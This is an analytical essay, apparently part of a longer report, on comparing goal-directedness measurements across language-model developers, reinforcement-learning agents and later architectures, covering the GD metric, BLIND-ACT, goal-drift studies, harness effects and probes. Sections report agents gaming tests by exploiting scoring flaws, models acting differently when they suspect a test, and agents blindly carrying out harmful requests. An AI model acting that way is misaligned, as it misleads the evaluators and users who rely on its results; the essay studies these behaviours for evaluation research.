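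### When the estimate of ability is wrong

Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15.0 cm, the simulation predicts 18.0 cm, and the model builds one of 17.0 cm. Then

GD = (17.0 − 15.0) / (18.0 − 15.0) = 0.67

Now suppose that the model did badly on the height subtask because it misread the instructions there, and the simulation predicts only 17.2 cm:

GD = (17.0 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0) = 0.91

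The model has the same ability and builds the same tower in both cases. If one developer's models tend to misread the subtask and another's don't, the first developer's models will look more goal-directed.

The real tasks leave even less room for error than this example. If heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, two random blocks add up to 15.0 cm on average. The tallest pair averages 16.25 cm with three blocks, 17.0 cm with four and 17.5 cm with five. With three blocks, random and perfect choices therefore differ by only 1.25 cm on average, so a 0.1 cm difference in average tower height changes GD by 0.08 points.

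A more basic problem is that the subtasks also require effort. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the readings and submitted 9.26 cm for a block that was 9.46 cm high. It could have kept measuring, but the simulation treats the errors from such runs as the limit of the model's ability. Two equally able models might both take four readings per block in the larger task. When a single block is the whole task, model A might take sixteen readings while model B still takes four. Model A would then get the lower GD because it worked harder on the subtask. A model that made equally little effort on the subtasks and the larger task would count as fully goal-directed.

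Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks, and they argue that the results support this, because models that reduced their effort equally on both would show no shortfall. This reasonably supports the claim that most models fell short, but it doesn't show that every developer's models put the same effort into the subtasks, which a comparison between developers requires.

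The subtasks also don't test whether a model can see how they fit together, so a model that couldn't would score low because it lacked planning ability. The researchers judged from the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks every model needed a hint that its first idea for a configuration might not be the best. Planning may also be more than one ability. Using data from three model families, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes "operational reasoning" from "structural enumeration" and finds that strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. Enumeration did not improve with model size or with more computation per answer. Two models with the same overall planning score could therefore fail on different kinds of tasks, and a single correction for planning ability would be wrong for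 at least one of them.

### Why a similar ranking proves less than invariance

The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. But a stable order doesn't establish measurement invariance. If the subtasks underestimated one family's abilities, its GD could be too high on every task and the order would still be stable.

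The design of the test makes it likely that a model's GD scores will agree somewhat across tasks. The predictions for Information Gathering and the Combined task both use the errors from the height subtask, and the predictions for every task except Information Gathering use the results on generating, evaluating and selecting configurations. One bad subtask estimate can therefore raise or lower a model's GD on several tasks.

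The falling-tower test, in which a model can rebuild a collapsed tower or stop, is better evidence because it doesn't require an estimate of ability. Its ranking matched the GD ranking except among the Gemini models. This could mean that something about the Gemini family affects its results on the two tests differently, but with only three Gemini models, it could also be a coincidence.

### Unfinished runs and missing models

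Everitt and colleagues left out unfinished runs, which were occasional for the smaller models and rare for the larger ones. But such a rule can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A finishes 24 of 30 runs, with an average GD of 0.9 on those runs, and model B finishes all 30 with an average of 0.8. A leads if the tester drops the unfinished runs, but if the tester counts them as zero, A's average falls to 0.72 and B leads.

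Counting runs that hit the step limit as failures isn't always right, and neither is dropping them, because models run out of steps for different reasons. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) compared two OpenAI models at operating a smartphone. The reasoning model o4-mini hit the step limit on ten tasks, while GPT-4o never hit it. According to the paper, this was because o4-mini often went back to correct its mistakes, whereas GPT-4o tended to carry on regardless. Counting those runs as failures would penalize o4-mini for persistence. But a model can also run out of steps because it repeats the same useless action, and dropping those runs would hide the problem.

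GD has no scores for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, so their place in the 2025 ranking is unknown. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but the models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. This could be a failure to pursue the goal, since the task requires real measurements, or a mismatch with the test's interface, which expects one action per message.

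### Ceilings, and tasks without clear parts

Critics have objected that GD was almost saturated from the start. The best models of early 2025 already scored close to 1, so the same tasks can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fell short even on such modest tasks. They also point out that a full score on one task doesn't make a model fully goal-directed in general, and that the best signal comes from tasks that a model can solve only by using all its capabilities. Harder tasks could therefore reveal differences between the top models, but the new scores would have to be linked to the old ones before anyone could compare them.

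Critics also object that GD works only for tasks that split into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole. Building a block tower is such a task, but it is hard to say which subtasks would predict how well a model could maintain a large program for a month. The researchers accept this limit but argue that an intrinsic property should show up on any task, so scores from tasks that split up should also be informative about those that don't. The similar rankings give this argument some support, but they all come from block-stacking tasks.

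### Training to refuse and to be brief

Besides ability, models from different developers may differ in the background goals they were trained to pursue. Everitt and colleagues note that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Such training could lead a model to measure each block only once, even though the prompt allows unlimited measurements. The researchers compare this with people and animals, who always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy. They argue that it is still worth measuring how strongly a model pursues the goal it was given. That seems right for someone choosing a model for a job, but a safety researcher might want to know whether the model would try harder if a user valued thoroughness more than speed, which can't be determined from a single score.

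Refusals are harder to interpret. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, a benchmark that tests for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The benchmark has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In 30, an innocent request turns out to involve something harmful, such as posting a death threat from a text file as a comment. Another 30 leave out important details. The last 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as making confidential files safer by giving everyone access.

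A language model, o4-mini, judged whether each agent intended to go ahead blindly and whether it carried the intention out:

| Model | Blind intention | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
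| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two small models, Llama and Qwen, carried out the fewest blind intentions, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to lack of skill rather than caution. Ranking the models by completed actions would therefore put Llama first for safety, even though only DeepSeek-R1 formed blind intentions more often than Llama did.

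DeepSeek-R1's score isn't comparable with the others because the model can't process images. The researchers gave it only a text description of the screen, while the other models also received screenshots. Its rate was 100% on the tasks with harmful context. One of the benchmark's examples involves sending a violent picture to a child, and a model that can't see the picture is less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

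Even a fair average can hide large differences. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are only 1.1 points apart overall, or one task out of 90. But on tasks with harmful context, GPT-5 went ahead blindly 73.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 93.1% of the time. On contradictory tasks, the rates were 96.6% for GPT-5 and 80.0% for GPT-4.1. If the benchmark had contained 40 tasks with harmful context instead of 30, and the rates had stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would have had the higher overall rate.

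Prompts also affected models differently, so two models with the same rate under one prompt can have very different rates under another. Shayegani and colleagues added instructions to consider safety and feasibility, and in one version to pause and reflect before every step. The added instructions cut GPT-4.1's rate from 84.4% to 44.4%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 84.4%, but its rate rose slightly with the reflective version.

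The judge also adds uncertainty. On 48 runs, it caught every case of blind intention that human annotators found, but about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm. All 48 runs came from GPT-4.1, so its accuracy on Claude or Llama is unknown. Contradictory and impossible tasks may be especially hard to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that the best model judge was nearly as accurate as humans at identifying an agent's subgoals and whether the agent had completed them. Judging feasibility was harder, and models tended to overestimate it when they reasoned for longer.

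Shayegani and colleagues conclude that models trained specifically to operate computers are less blindly goal-directed. Two of those three models come from Anthropic, so this could partly be a difference between developers. The third, OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, scored 11 to 13 points below OpenAI's general models, which gives the conclusion some independent support.

A low score is also debatable evidence of weak goal-directedness. For example, a user might ask an agent to protect confidential files by running a command that gives everyone access to them. An agent that refuses looks less goal-directed if the tester defines the goal as running the command, but more goal-directed if the tester defines it as the user's evident purpose, keeping the files confidential. Developers train models to handle such requests differently, so a comparison between their models depends on which definition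 the tester chose.

### The same model in two harnesses

Models from different developers may also perform differently because of the software around them, called the harness. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. These scores measure capability rather than goal-directedness, but the model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. If researchers ran one developer's model in its own harness and another's in a generic one, they could easily attribute such a gap to the models.

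GD removes part of this effect, because the model performs the subtasks and the full task in the same harness. An interface that makes every action harder will lower both the actual and the predicted results. But help with managing context matters more in a long task than in a short one. In the tower example, suppose the prediction stays at 18.0 cm and a better memory system raises the actual height from 17.0 to 17.8 cm. GD then rises from 0.67 to 0.93 with the same model.

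Using one harness for every model is a sensible default, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats its standard harness as the basis for like-for-like comparisons, but a single harness may not suit all models equally well. Each model could instead be given the harness it works best in, but the score then reflects the whole system, not just the model. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks with harmless-looking instructions. Some agents were single models that operated the computer directly, and others were frameworks in which an orchestrator splits up the request and passes the pieces to a component that clicks and types. That component may never see the whole request, so a blind action could result from how the framework divided the work.

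### Deciding what counts as cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test in a way the tester didn't intend, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Depending on how METR treated the cheating, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR does not consider these figures robust, and its tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably. Like the ARC scores, the figures concern capability, but the choice of scoring rule changed them more than twentyfold.

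If two developers' models cheat at different rates, the rule can also decide which one comes first. Suppose that each of two models attempts 100 tasks. Model A solves 50 honestly and cheats on 10, while model B solves 40 honestly and cheats on 40:

| Treatment of cheating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 50% | 40% |
| Left out | 56% | 67% |
| Counts as success | 60% | 80% |

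None of these rules is neutral in a test of goal-directedness. A model that searches for a flaw in the scoring program may be working hard towards a high score but not at all towards the result the user wanted. Counting the run as a failure measures pursuit of the stated goal but treats determined cheating the same as giving up. Reporting the cheating rate separately distinguishes the two.

### Recognising a test

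Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. BLIND-ACT, for example, includes a request to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. A model that takes this for a trick might refuse more readily than it would with a real user, or it might play along because nothing is at stake.

Suppose two models each score 0.6 in ordinary use and 0.8 when they recognise a test. If model A recognises the test in 10% of runs and model B in 50%, their average scores will be 0.62 and 0.70. Model B will look more goal-directed, even though both score the same in ordinary use. To correct for this, a tester would need to know how often each model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested would give only a lower limit on how often a model recognises the test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

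The prompt for the GD tasks describes the model as an agent in an interactive environment with a task to solve, so the tasks measure how hard models try in what is openly an exercise. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, took more care to make their tasks realistic. They built a simulated investment firm and kept only news articles and emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet considered more likely to be real than synthetic. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written many of those texts and was one of the four models they tested. Texts that it found realistic may not seem realistic to other developers' models.

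### Do the tests rank the same models alike?

If GD, BLIND-ACT and the goal-drift tests all measured goal-directedness, they should rank models in broadly the same order. Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. In the study by Arike and colleagues, the agent manages a portfolio with a goal such as minimising emissions, while emails and news articles pressure it to pursue another, such as profit. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2.

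The researchers count any change in the other direction as zero before they average over 20 runs, so a model with more random behaviour will look less faithful to its goal. For example, a model whose investments vary at random, 0.1 above its usual share in half of the runs and 0.1 below in the rest, would get a drift score of 0.05 even though it hadn't drifted.

The models' ranking by goal drift changed greatly between settings. When the assigned goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. In another setting, the agents had to pursue profit first and then return to cutting emissions, under a prompt that strongly emphasized the assigned goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least in this setting, with no drift in its purchases in any of 240 simulations, while GPT-4o mini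 drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

The settings differ in several ways, so no single cause explains the reversal. The strength of the prompt mattered more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o than for the two smaller models. The values developers train into their models probably also played a part, since messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. A model that drifts in response to such a message may be following its training rather than losing track of its goal.

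BLIND-ACT has no models in common with either of the other tests. GD and the goal-drift tests share two exact model versions, GPT-4o from November 2024 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from October 2024. In the goal-drift tests, GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku when the assigned goal was profit and the prompt was weak. But when the agents had to switch goals, GPT-4o was less likely than Haiku to end up stating a goal that departed from the assigned one. Whichever model has the higher GD, the GD ranking therefore agrees with one of these results and contradicts the other.

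The results for Anthropic's models are hard to combine into a comparison between developers because they come from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most goal-directed models on GD, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal best when goals switched, and the Claude 4 models had the lowest rates on BLIND-ACT. Anthropic's models could be both unusually goal-directed and unusually willing to question a goal, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had one of the highest drift scores under the weaker prompt.

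## Can one behavioural test serve language models, reinforcement-learning agents and later designs?

The language models compared so far could all read the same prompt, but a conventional reinforcement-learning agent can't read prompts. To compare the two, a tester has to find a task that both can attempt, and then work out whether it is really the same task for both.

If the test is a grid with walls and a goal square, a reinforcement-learning agent will usually have trained in many similar grids, while a language model may never have seen one. The agent's training can be very long. In *CoinRun* (2023), an experiment with a simple platform game, the agent practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

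### What a tester can match

| | Reinforcement-learning agent | Language model | Possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Array or image | Text | Show both the same cells, and check that each can tell where things are |
| Actions | One move per step | Words that a harness turns into moves | Allow the same four moves, one per turn |
| Memory | Often only the current view | The whole conversation | Show the whole grid at every step |
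| Time | Usually one pass through the network per move | Up to thousands of tokens of reasoning per move | Set the same limit on moves, and vary the reasoning |
| Practice | Millions of steps in similar grids | Little or none | Use layouts that are new to both |
| Source of the goal | Reward during training | A sentence in the prompt | Train the agent on many goals, and give it the current one as an input |

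Matching the actions matters even for MEG, whose value depends on how many there are.

Showing the agent the whole grid avoids a serious problem with memory. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding each cell until the agent came within three cells of it. Even with the full history of the run, GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. A low score on that version would have been weak evidence about either model's goals.

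A harness can make up for some of this. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a report by the developer of one such harness, the memory system alone added 11.8 points on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

Time is also hard to equalise. Arghal and colleagues had to run GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting because otherwise it would not finish reasoning about large, dense grids within 10,000 tokens. A tester can give both systems the same number of moves, but there is no obvious way to equate a token of reasoning with a pass through a small network.

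Everitt and colleagues work with "goal-conditional" agents, which receive the task as part of their input. A tester could train a reinforcement-learning agent to take the coordinates of the goal square as an input, so that it would receive its goal at test time, as a language model does. But GD also requires subtasks, and an agent that can only walk to a pair of coordinates can't estimate the length of a path when asked.

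Some differences would remain after this matching. The language model has learned associations from vast amounts of human text, and these can't be removed without replacing the model. Training it on grids would even out the practice, but it would also change the system under test. The language model might also ignore a written instruction because of other things it has learned to do. The reinforcement-learning agent may have no equivalent failure, because coordinates have meaning for it only through its reward training.

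### One model in 300 grids

Arghal and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested only one system, GPT-OSS-20B, and could therefore control much more. They built their grids in MiniGrid, a toolkit for reinforcement-learning research, and wrote each cell as exactly one token to reduce the risk that the model would misread the layout because of how it splits up text. They used five grid sizes, from seven-by-seven to fifteen-by-fifteen, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with no loops. They generated ten random grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

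The share of optimal moves fell as walls were added, from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers estimated how likely the model was to make each move by counting its moves over repeated runs. They didn't use token probabilities because a reasoning model has already chosen a move by the time it writes its answer, and so gives that move a probability close to 1. Counting also works for any system that a tester can run repeatedly.

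The reflected, rotated, transposed and swapped grids keep the same size, wall density and shortest path length. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference on any metric. For success rate and accuracy, the p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95, and the largest effect size was 0.11.

These averages could still miss a directional bias. If a model prefers to move right, a reflection will help it on grids where the goal was on the left and hurt it on grids where the goal was on the right. With goals on both sides, the average change could be close to zero. The perfect results on open floors make a strong preference unlikely, but grouping the grids by the direction of the goal would be a more sensitive check.

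The transformations also preserve difficulty only in that the shortest path stays the same length. A language model reads a grid row by row, so it might find a long vertical wall harder to follow than a horizontal one. An agent that sees images might not have this trouble, but it might get lost in a rotated maze if all its training mazes had the same orientation. GPT-OSS-20B was the only main subject, so the study tests invariance across layouts but not across architectures.

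The model was less reliable when a grid contained something that looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In grids with no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves in those grids went towards the key, but about half of random wrong moves might do the same. A third kind of grid offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, against 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs that gap could easily be chance.

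The prompt may have contributed, as well as the model's associations from games. For all of these grids, it included a fairly long explanation of how keys work, with emphasis on the agent's need to pick up the key before it can open the door. A tester could separate the two explanations by removing that passage or by replacing the key with an object that has no such associations.

The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. A probe with a hidden layer identified around 70% of the cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it was much worse at locating walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right according to the decoded map, which suggests that the model often chose sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. However, an average of 82.5% of all moves were optimal for the decoded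 map, compared with 86.9% for the real grid, so the decoded map can't capture everything the model was acting on.

### Reinforcement-learning agents with the wrong goal

Reinforcement-learning agents also collect keys they don't need. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

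In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. In the best-known example, agents were trained on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a similar experiment, a simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

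A success rate alone can overstate how strongly an agent pursues a goal. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure might look like moderately strong pursuit of the coin, but the standard agent's small lead may have come only from being better at dodging monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also applied the agents-and-devices test of Orseau and colleagues to paths in a small grid. The test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a policy that always found the goal and to one that always walked to the goal's old position. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorised a single route and then got stuck. The test therefore detects goal-directed behaviour even when the goal is wrong, whereas a score for reaching the coin would be near zero for the agent that runs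 to the end of the level. Anyone comparing a language model with such an agent has to say whether they are measuring goal-directedness or success at the intended goal.

Evaluators also have to report how a CoinRun agent was trained, because small changes to the training levels can determine whether it pursues the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably if 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and learned to find them anywhere. Whether a language model scores higher than a CoinRun agent could therefore depend on where the coins were during the agent's training.

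The detours for keys show why it is difficult to use one test for both kinds of system. A tester who counted detours might give GPT-OSS-20B and the chest-opening agent the same score, but the agent's detours came from its training reward, while the language model's probably came from human text or its prompt. A new prompt might stop the language model's detours but would not affect the other agent's.

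### Intervening instead of watching

A tester who only watches an agent in its usual environment can't tell whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because the two are always in the same place. Moving the coin lets the tester see which one the agent goes to. More generally, a tester can change something and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in response.

Moving the goal tests whether the agent tracks it or has learned a location. Separating the goal from a cue that normally accompanies it tests which of the two the agent responds to. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then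 offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

The tester can also change the value of an outcome, as psychologists do to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Suppose reaching the goal square now loses ten points instead of earning ten. The tester can tell a language model this in one sentence. A reinforcement-learning agent whose training has ended doesn't normally see its reward, so it will keep walking to the square as if by habit. The two systems might have been equally responsive to reward during training.

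Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn such interventions into a definition: agents are systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

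right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the cheese is usually on the left instead, or the ice changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, these two numbers swap. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will then go left, while one that has merely learned to go right will keep going right. The definition also excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

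Language models and reinforcement-learning agents differ in how they can meet the condition that the mouse must know about the change. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans pass easily because we can tell them about the change. A trained reinforcement-learning policy generally fails because it no longer learns, but its training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a changed environment. By the same reasoning, a language model with fixed weights could pass if it reads about the change in its prompt and acts on it. Testing only the trained policy would therefore favour the language model, while including the policy's training process would mean comparing a finished model with a learning process. Kenton and colleagues think it is often right to include the process that created a system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

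### When the agent's world model is wrong

A tester who doesn't know what a system believes can draw the wrong conclusion from even a well-designed intervention. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for systems that always choose the action with the highest expected utility according to their own model of the world. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

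Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the original environment, A succeeds for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Every patient then receives a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree exactly on the original data, including how often each treatment succeeds at each blood pressure. Their equations give these success rates after the change:

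| World model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B and one with the second will choose A, although both have the goal of helping the patient recover. Someone who believed the first model and saw the AI choose A might conclude that it no longer had that goal.

The theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out an action, and ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in the original environment. The same intervention can therefore be informative for one system and not for another. For example, moving the goal is familiar to an agent that trained with goals all over the grid, but far outside the experience of an agent that trained with a single fixed goal. The grounding assumption is also more plausible for a reinforcement-learning agent tested where it trained than for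 a language model reading an unfamiliar map. The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded contain mistakes, which is a reason to doubt the assumption for GPT-OSS-20B.

A result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) is more encouraging. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy must encode a model of its environment, so a tester could in principle recover that model from its choices. The original proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, though the recovered model is then less accurate. Neither the CoinRun agent nor the cheese-seeking mouse is general in this sense, since each knows only one goal. The original paper also cautions that the proof doesn't show that the agent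 uses its model to plan. (Researchers have since found signs of planning inside some reinforcement-learning agents.)

### Tests that both kinds of system have taken

Nobody seems to have published goal-directedness scores for a language model and a conventional reinforcement-learning agent on the same measure. However, researchers have given both kinds of system the same capability tests, and these give some idea of the practical problems of comparing them.

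In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tasks from animal psychology. Players find reward spheres by going behind walls, crossing ramps or using simple tools. The researchers gave the models the same 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had completed, and compared the results with those of agents from a 2019 competition. The children did better than the language models of the time.

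The tasks were the same, but the conditions differed. The environment requires an action for every frame, which would have been too expensive with a language model, so the models wrote short scripts such as "turn 90 degrees, then go forward 10 units". They received no new image until a script had finished, so they couldn't correct a mistake partway through. Training also differed. The language models had no special training for the arena, and the competition agents were tested on tasks they hadn't seen, but *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) also reports results for agents that had trained on the test tasks.

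ARC-AGI-3 deals better with the source of the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions stating the objective and have to infer it, so a language model can't read it in the prompt. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a completed level earns full credit if the player used as many actions as people playing it for the first time, partial credit if it used more, and up to 115% if it used fewer. An unfinished level earns nothing. This scoring lets us compare how efficiently systems with very different internal designs use actions, but it ignores how long they think before each one.

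*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning system based on an image-processing network led the early results with 12.58%. Language models have since scored far higher. These scores can't be used to compare goal-directedness, because a system that never works out the objective scores low however persistently it would have pursued it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, and applies the definition to both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow if she wouldn't bother when they were certain to grow anyway. The behavioural version assumes that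 the agent adapts optimally when outcomes are guaranteed in this way, and it identifies which outcomes an agent intends, not how strongly it pursues them.

A simple test based on the definition is to give the agent the useless key at the start and see whether it still makes the detour. This would be easy with GPT-OSS-20B, because its prompt already had a line stating whether it was carrying the key. The chest-opening agent of Langosco and colleagues saw its collected keys as pictures in a corner of the screen, and it sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach them. Giving that agent a key could therefore create a new distraction, so the same intervention would test different things in the two systems.

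### Later designs

State-space language models read text one token at a time and compress it into a memory of fixed size, instead of looking back over all of it with attention. The grid test works for them unchanged because the prompt repeats the goal and the whole grid before every move. If a test states the goal only once, at the start of a long task, a low score may mean that the model forgot the goal. A tester could check this by repeating the goal at every step in half of the runs.

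Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once over several passes. Counting moves over repeated runs works for them as well as for any other system. It is less clear how to treat time, because the model may settle on its answer before it finishes its reasoning, and its computation is measured in passes instead of tokens. The model could also easily write a whole route at once. If the harness accepted that, the model, much like the scripts in Animal-AI, could not react to what happened along the way.

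Systems of several agents violate a more basic assumption, that there is one policy to score. Langosco and colleagues say that such systems don't fit naturally into a division between agents and devices. The method of Kenton and colleagues goes wrong when a human and a robot have the same goal, because it attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Treating a team of language models as one agent may be acceptable if the tester wants a score for the whole team. A team of six agents with a shared world model held the best published score on ARC-AGI-3 for a time, and scoring it didn't require dividing the credit among them. But a team's score can't be assigned to any of its members, and replacing one of them may change it.

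The same question arises inside ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. Many have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Kenton and colleagues show that one can correctly describe such a system as two agents with different goals or, in less detail, as one agent. The CoinRun agent ran through the permeable wall even though its critic had given the highest value to the spot just in front of the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals, and a behavioural test detects only the actor's goal.

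## Can readings of internal goal representations be compared between architectures?

Probe readings are hard to compare between networks because the same information can be easy to extract from one and hard to extract from another. But probes can reveal goals that show up only inside a network, as with the critic in CoinRun, which behavioural tests can miss. Probing also seems to avoid the problem of giving a language model and a reinforcement-learning agent the same task.

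### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a probe, a researcher runs a network on many inputs and records the activations at one layer. Each recording gets a label, such as the direction of the agent's next move. A linear probe then gives every possible label k a score:

score(k) = w(k) · h

Here h is the list of activations and w(k) is a list of weights, one for each activation. Training adjusts the weights until the correct label usually has the highest score, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new recordings.

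The result depends on the probe as well as the network. Arghal and colleagues predicted the next action from the same GPT-OSS-20B activations with 50.6% accuracy using a one-layer probe and 66.5% using a two-layer probe. The choice of layer, the amount of training data and the width of the network also matter. With five labels, a linear probe has 160 weights if it reads 32 activations and 15,000 if it reads 3,000, so a wider network gives it many more ways to fit the data.

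Suppose a probe for the agent's next direction is right 90% of the time in network A and 80% of the time in network B. Three further checks might give these invented results:

| Check | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 90% | 80% |
| Same kind of probe on the raw input | 88% | 50% |
| Same kind of probe with random labels | 85% | 45% |
| Steering makes the agent change direction | 5% | 60% |

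In A's grids, a simple probe can almost predict the answer from the picture alone, so A's activations add little. The third row is a control task, in which the tester assigns each grid layout a fixed random direction and trains a new probe on these labels. A's probe does nearly as well as before, which suggests it can succeed by memorising layouts. In the last row, the tester changes the activations the probe reads and checks whether the agent moves differently. B apparently uses the information, whereas A mostly doesn't, at least in the form the probe found.

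None of this makes B more goal-directed than A. B may represent the route to the goal perfectly and still give up halfway.

### Recognising goal-directed policies

Most probes look for one particular piece of information. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems in general. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One picks a random action for every state. The other picks a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The score of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

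G(policy) = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | random actions)

An agent in a world of two rooms can stay where it is or move to the other room. It has four possible policies, so random actions give each a probability of 1/4. If each room has a random reward for every step spent there, the optimal policy is to go to the better room and stay. "Always go to the left room" and "always go to the right room" are then each optimal with probability 1/2, twice their probability under random actions, so both score 2. Always staying in the starting room and switching rooms forever are never optimal, so both score 0.

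The score, like MEG, depends on the environment. Three connected rooms allow 27 policies, and going straight to one room and staying there scores (1/3) / (1/27) = 9. Adding the third room alone therefore makes an agent with this simple habit look more than four times as goal-directed.

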